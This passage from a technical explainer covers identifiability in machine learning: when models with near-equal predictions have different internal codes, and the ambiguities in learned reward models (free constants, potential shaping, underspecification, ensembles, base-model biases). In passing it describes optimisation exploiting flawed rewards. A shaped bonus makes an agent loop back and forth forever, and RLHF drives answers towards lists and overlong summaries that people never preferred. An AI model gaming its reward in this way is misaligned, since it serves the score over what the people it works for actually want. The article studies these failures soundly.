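The proof requires L to be invertible, which means the token vectors must differ in every direction of the code space. The codes must also span that space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and codes with far fewer dimensions, so these conditions are easy to meet. The result establishes statistical but not structural identifiability.

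### Nearly equal predictions, very different codes

Two trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent codes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' codes can be far from any linear relation even when the KL divergence between their predictions is arbitrarily small.

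In their construction, the first model's vectors for six classes lie at equal angles around a circle, all with length ρ, and every image's code has length 1 and points towards the vector of its class. A second model assigns the same six vectors to the classes in a different order, and each image's code now points towards its class's new vector. Unless the new order is a rotation or mirror image of the old one, no linear map turns the first model's codes into the second's.

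When ρ is 3, each model gives the correct class a probability of only 68%, and most of the rest goes to the two neighbouring classes, so the models' probabilities for the wrong classes differ visibly. When ρ is 18, both models give the correct class more than 99.9%. Suppose "dog" is next to "cat" in one model and two places away in the other. For a picture of a cat, the log-probabilities of "dog" differ by 18, but both probabilities are so small that this adds only about 0.002 to the KL divergence.

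Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models of this kind. They measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the codes are linearly related and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction gives two classifiers that both fit a labelled dataset almost perfectly and have unrelated codes.

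Something similar happens in real training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 with two-dimensional codes on CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

This shows that equal loss does not imply similar codes, but it isn't an example of the theorem, because the two runs' predictions differed considerably (the KL divergence was about 1.1) even though they were equally good on average. Two-dimensional codes also force ten classes into a ring, where each class can have only two neighbours. With more dimensions, a class can be close to all the classes it resembles.

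### A better measure of closeness

The KL divergence gives almost no weight to differences between tiny probabilities, yet the linear identifiability proof uses the logarithm of every probability. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models by the average squared difference between their logits, after shifting each model's logits to have mean zero. It proves that if this distance is small enough, the models' codes are close to linearly related. The guarantee is weaker when the logits hardly vary in some direction.

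A small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum q, but the bound is

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log q)²/q) · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, q can be at most 0.00002. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 23,000, a bound too loose to be useful.

The choice of measure matters for distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to match its logits. On CIFAR-100, the KL-trained students had 48% accuracy and the logit-matching students 49%, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.52 and 0.76, respectively. On a simple artificial dataset, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.999, with equal accuracy.

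In a third test, the teacher's codes also contained attributes of birds, such as crest colour. A linear classifier predicting these attributes scored just above the 3% expected by chance on the KL-trained students' codes, and far better on those of students trained to match the logits. But on the artificial dataset and the birds, the logit-trained students also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation rather than from the measure itself.

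### Do large models converge on the same code?

These results seem to conflict with reports that independently trained models become more alike as they grow, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Roeder and co-authors found that codes came closer to being linearly related as models and datasets grew. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of JEPA models on different views of the same scenes, with each model trained independently. The best linear map from one model's codes to the other's explained 89% of the variance for toys photographed from directions 160° apart, and 85% for the front and rear cameras of a car.

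The controls make the JEPA figures less impressive. A linear map still explained 62% when the images' pixels were shuffled, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the models representing the scene. For ImageNet photographs, one comparison gives 87% and another only 49%. The agreement also isn't specific to prediction, since MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 99% on the toys.

Theorems about dissimilar codes and reports of convergence can both be right. The 2025 theorem proves that models with similar predictions and different codes exist, but it does not prove that training often finds them. Similar runs may reach only a small part of the solution set. Codes can also be partly similar. In the CIFAR-10 runs, cars and trucks were always neighbours, although the rest of the ring changed. A measure that counts shared neighbours could show agreement where a test for a linear relation shows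 little.

The predictions of large language models may also be close in the stronger sense measured by logit distance. Many texts have several plausible continuations, so the training loss depends on more than one probability, whereas a photograph usually has a single correct label. It is uncertain how much this helps, because Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible. In those cases, the loss depends little on the probabilities of the others.

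One could find out by training large models from different seeds and measuring how similar their codes are and how far apart their predictions are, including predictions for unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2025, using 20 seeds for each of five network widths from 16 to 256 and a measure based on log-probabilities. Wider networks had closer predictions and more similar codes, and varied less between seeds. If large language models behave the same way, the theorems would explain why their final codes converge. If their codes are similar but their logits are far apart, the convergence must come from the architecture, the optimiser or the data. No comparable identifiability theorem exists for codes in earlier layers, so these three factors are the only explanations available there so far.

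## Reward models that fit the same preferences

Adding the same number to all of a softmax classifier's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Similarly, a reward model's scores can change in some ways while still fitting the same preferences, which limits how people can use them.

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), which should be higher the more people like the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns scores that explain their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Like a latent code, the score itself is hidden. Other reward models infer the score from behaviour, such as the routes that experienced drivers take.

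### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Most reward models for language assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An option that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% probability of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

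Suppose two reward models score responses to the same two prompts, A and B. The second model scores every response to A 5 points lower than the first model does, and every response to B 7 points higher.

| Prompt | Answer | First model | Second model | Chance of beating the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | 2 | −3 | 88% |
| Capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0 | −5 | 12% |
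| Write a poem | Poem A | 1 | 8 | 73% |
| Write a poem | Poem B | 0 | 7 | 27% |

Both models have the same loss on any set of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in general, r(x, y) + C(x) fits as well as r(x, y) for any function C of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the same limit for scores that are weighted sums of features. Comparisons can't reveal the weight of a feature that both answers share, such as the length of the prompt, because that weight doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

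This ambiguity is harmless when all the candidates answer the same prompt. Best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, makes the same choice whatever C is. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original language model π₀, so the best new model has the same form as the best verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

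where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every answer to x, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are made to add up to 1.

Comparing scores across prompts is unreliable. Someone who discards every answer with a negative score would keep "Canberra" with the first model and discard it with the second.

### Potential shaping in tasks with several steps

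In a task with several steps, the reward depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest total reward. Rewards one step later usually count for less by a factor γ. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to the reward leave the best policy the same. One such change is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state (zero for states where the task ends) and replaces the reward R by

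R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take three states, Start, Middle and End, with γ = 0.9. Let the potentials be 4, 10 and 0.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0.9 · 10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Middle to End | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Start to End | 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2 |

With the original reward, going through Middle earns 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 and going straight to End earns 6. With the shaped reward, the totals are 5 and 2. Both fall by 4, the potential of Start, because the potential that the agent gains on entering Middle cancels when it leaves. Going through Middle is still the better route, even though the shaped reward gives nothing for the move from Middle to End.

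A bonus without this cancellation can change the best policy. Suppose the agent can also move back from Middle to Start for a reward of 0, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 to every move from Start to Middle. Going through Middle to End now earns 12, but moving back and forth forever earns 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to bonuses not derived from a potential. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

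Shaping can still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on an agent's updates as starting with different estimates of how good each action is.

Potential shaping limits what one can infer from an expert's behaviour. If an expert chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, the route through Middle has a probability of 95% under both rewards, because its total reward is 3 higher in each case. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such choices depend only on differences between the actions available in a state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that potentials are essentially the only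 ambiguity when the environment and γ are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, where rewards can also differ on events that the expert's behaviour never produces.

The constant C(x) in RLHF is a one-step case of potential shaping. The prompt is the starting state and every answer ends the task, so shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the score of every answer to x.

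### Matching the data to the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given computation, such as finding the best policy, exactly when any two rewards that would produce the same data under unlimited observation also give the same result. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's test for tasks computed from latent codes has the same form.

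In the three-state example, the expert's behaviour is enough to determine the best route but not how much the expert values the last move, which could be 10 or 0.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what ambiguity remains in the reward function for many kinds of data. The table gives their main results, including whether each kind of data is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

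| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Choices of an expert who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its average | Yes |
| Exact total reward of whole episodes | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for moves that never occur | Yes |
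| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | The same, but the starting potential can be any constant | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Only rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of rewards and which are zero | Not always |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones about the size of reward differences. If people prefer one episode to another 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward difference of 1, and 88% implies a difference of 2. A judge who never made mistakes would choose the better episode every time in both cases, so we couldn't tell the two differences apart. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or toss a coin for either 0 or a prize. Prizes of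 8 and 20 give the same order of outcomes, but the coin toss is worth 4 on average with the first prize and 10 with the second. The extra information depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rates the model assumes.

The table's comparisons can involve episodes with different starting states, so only one constant is free. In RLHF, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves one constant free for each prompt.

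### When the environment changes

A reward that is good enough in one environment may fail in another. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road with a reward of 6 or a shortcut that succeeds half the time. The true reward for the shortcut is 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it averages 5 and the robot should take the road. A false reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure has the same average, so it explains the same behaviour. If repairs raise the success rate to 90%, the robot should take the shortcut, which now averages 9 under the true reward, but a robot using the false reward would stay on the road because the shortcut would average only 1.

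The false reward can be wrong by any amount. A reward of 123.75 for success and −113.75 for failure also averages 5 before the repairs, but it averages 100 afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data leave shifts between outcomes undetermined, the learned reward can imply any average wherever the new environment's outcome probabilities differ from the old ones. The theorem requires a reward that depends on the outcome of an action. A reward that depends only on the state and the action leaves nothing to shift between outcomes, but it can't represent a preference for success over failure.

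Observing choices in both environments narrows down the possible rewards. If the shortcut averages 5 at a success rate of 50% and 9 at a success rate of 90%, its reward must be 10 for success and 0 for failure. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each source distinguishes between some reward functions that the other does not.

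### Ties on finite data

All of these results assume unlimited data. Real datasets also leave near-ties between rewards that differ on answers the data rarely or never cover.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its correctness and its length, and in every training pair the better answer is one unit more correct and one unit longer. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. The three reward models below all give the better answer in each training pair an 88% chance of being preferred, but their predictions differ for a new pair in which the wrong answer is longer.

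| Weights (correctness, length) | Short correct answer, features (1, 1) | Long wrong answer, features (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 |

More training pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these models. Real datasets usually contain a few pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so the models don't fit the data exactly equally well, but this evidence may be so weak that the seed or the starting weights determine which model training produces.

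*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces reliably do well on held-out data from the training distribution but vary in how they perform on other data. Unlike non-identifiability, underspecification does not require the models to fit the training distribution exactly equally well. It is especially a problem for reward models, because a language model that learns to maximise their scores starts to produce answers unlike those that people compared.

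Eisenstein and colleagues measured this in 2023. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, each time with a different seed for the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The table gives average accuracy on held-out data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

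| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful answers | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored that answer much lower than it did, while models from the same run gave scores closer to its own. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at every model size. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak.

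All 16 candidates answered the same prompt, so the free constant can't explain the different choices. The models can also have equal accuracy without agreeing on the held-out data, since two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs can disagree on up to 57% of them.

### Combining several reward models

One response is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. But the free constants cause trouble when the scores are combined. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a cautious developer uses the lower score for each answer.

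| Constant added | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 10 to the first model | 0 | 1 | B |
| 10 to the second model | 2 | 0 | A |

The minimum is the score from whichever model has the lower constant. Medians and standard deviations have similar problems, but the mean still ranks answers to the same prompt correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore centred each pair's scores around zero by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. This makes scores comparable across models but not across prompts, because two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another would both be centred at zero.

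With the constants removed, ensembles did better than single models. For Reddit summaries, a single model of the largest size selected answers that beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from different pretraining runs reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of these models' errors. PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on these preferences, also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements showed more cases in which reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

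Developers can combine the scores in several ways. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive many of them from one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible scores of one answer. With two equally likely scores of 1 and 3, the result is 2.00 for β = 100, 1.57 for β = 1 and 1.07 for β = 0.1. A large β gives the mean, a small β gives the worst case, and the values in between are close to the mean minus a penalty for variance. Because β is also the strength of the penalty for leaving the original language model, the formula links the choice of rule to the way the language model learns.

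Variance can also guide the training of the language model directly. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. This spread does not by itself show that the models rank answers differently, because each can add its own constant to its scores. The researchers also trained GPT-2 eighty times in the ordinary way and eighty times with a stronger penalty where the reward models disagreed. When scored by a larger reward model, 29% of the ordinary runs ended up worse than the original GPT-2, compared with 5% of the runs with the stronger penalty. The average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly, so the method mainly prevented bad runs.

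An ensemble takes less compute to train if its members share one language model and only several small networks, or heads, are trained to turn the model's internal code into scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares this design with three others, including an ensemble that adjusts all the layers through small add-on matrices (LoRA). It also centres the heads' scores, because otherwise their standard deviation would partly measure the arbitrary constant in each head's scores. No method was consistently best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and ensembles of heads did much better on a language model already tuned to predict preferences. A head can't recover information that the shared code lacks, so its errors depend heavily on that code. The study measured accuracy and calibration but did not test whether the uncertainty estimates prevent failures during reinforcement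 learning.

### What the starting model adds

If pretraining matters this much, the choice of base model should matter too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The base models' own word probabilities showed the same difference.

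The team then trained new reward models on both bases with identical preferences and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In other runs, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still showed a gap with 100,000 comparisons. So did an existing pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training included a term that preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

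One-word answers to such questions differ greatly from the answers in most preference datasets, so one would expect the starting weights to have the most influence there. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds a milder effect on ordinary answers, with reward models leaning slightly towards text written by their own base model, even after the models are separated by training data.

### Anchoring the score

The Bradley–Terry model has a fixed amount of noise, so it can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer the first of two answers is then

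Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76%. So do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. Comparisons therefore no longer determine the scale. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection by the mean, but in reinforcement learning, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty β.

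To remove the ambiguity, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add labels for single answers. Each label records whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If an answer passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

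For thresholds of 0 and 2, here are two answers with the same mean but different spreads:

| Passes the low threshold | Passes the high threshold | Mean r | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 98% | 50% | 2 | 1 |

One threshold would not be enough, because a pass rate of 84% at a threshold of zero fits any answer whose mean score equals its standard deviation. Using the same thresholds for every prompt also removes the free constant C(x), which comparisons alone cannot remove.

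The labels in the experiments came from an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge. On a dataset of about 8,000 comparisons, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The Gaussian model without anchors did about as well as the ordinary one overall. During reinforcement learning with this model, however, answers soon got worse according to a separate reward model, while answers stayed good with the anchored versions.

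None of the competing models received the extra labels from a strong judge, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of those labels from the benefit of identifying the variance. The labels also differ from those in the theorem, which assumes that an answer passes a threshold with some probability because people's opinions vary. In the experiments, each answer gets a fixed label based on cut-offs applied to one score. The learned standard deviation may therefore partly reflect how hard the judge's label is to predict instead of how much people disagree.

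Other realistic additions to the model create more ambiguities. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator an unknown level of trust that multiplies the difference between scores. Doubling all scores and halving all trust levels leaves this product unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both. A developer therefore can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the annotators are honest and the reward is right, or the annotators are malicious and the reward has the wrong sign. The developer has to add an assumption, such as that most annotators are honest. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies people who weigh several hidden rewards at once. With two rewards, the only ambiguity is which is which, but with three or more there are infinitely many equivalent solutions, related by orthogonal transformations such as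 rotations.

### Ambiguous rewards and wrong rewards

A reward model can also fail when the data determine its scores uniquely, apart from an added constant. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. More data won't correct these predictions, because the error comes from assuming that a single score for each answer explains the choices.

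Biased comparisons have a similar effect. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model that fits their comparisons well will learn that preference. Models trained from different seeds will agree, so an ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low.

Reward models can also share an error that the data don't require. Eisenstein and colleagues found two such cases, which probably have different causes. In one, after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble as a whole. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The data therefore showed no overall preference for lists, but most of the models seem to have learned one.

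Summaries, however, doubled in length under the ensemble. The preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the models had extended this tendency far beyond the lengths that people had judged. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close decisions near the training data but underestimate it far from that data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

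New comparisons of the optimised answers can help tell these causes apart. If people reject the long summaries, the original data did not determine their value, and adding the new comparisons to the training data should correct the score. If people still choose the long summaries even though they are worse by an independent standard, such as how well readers can answer questions about the original post, the comparisons are biased, and collecting more will not remove the bias.
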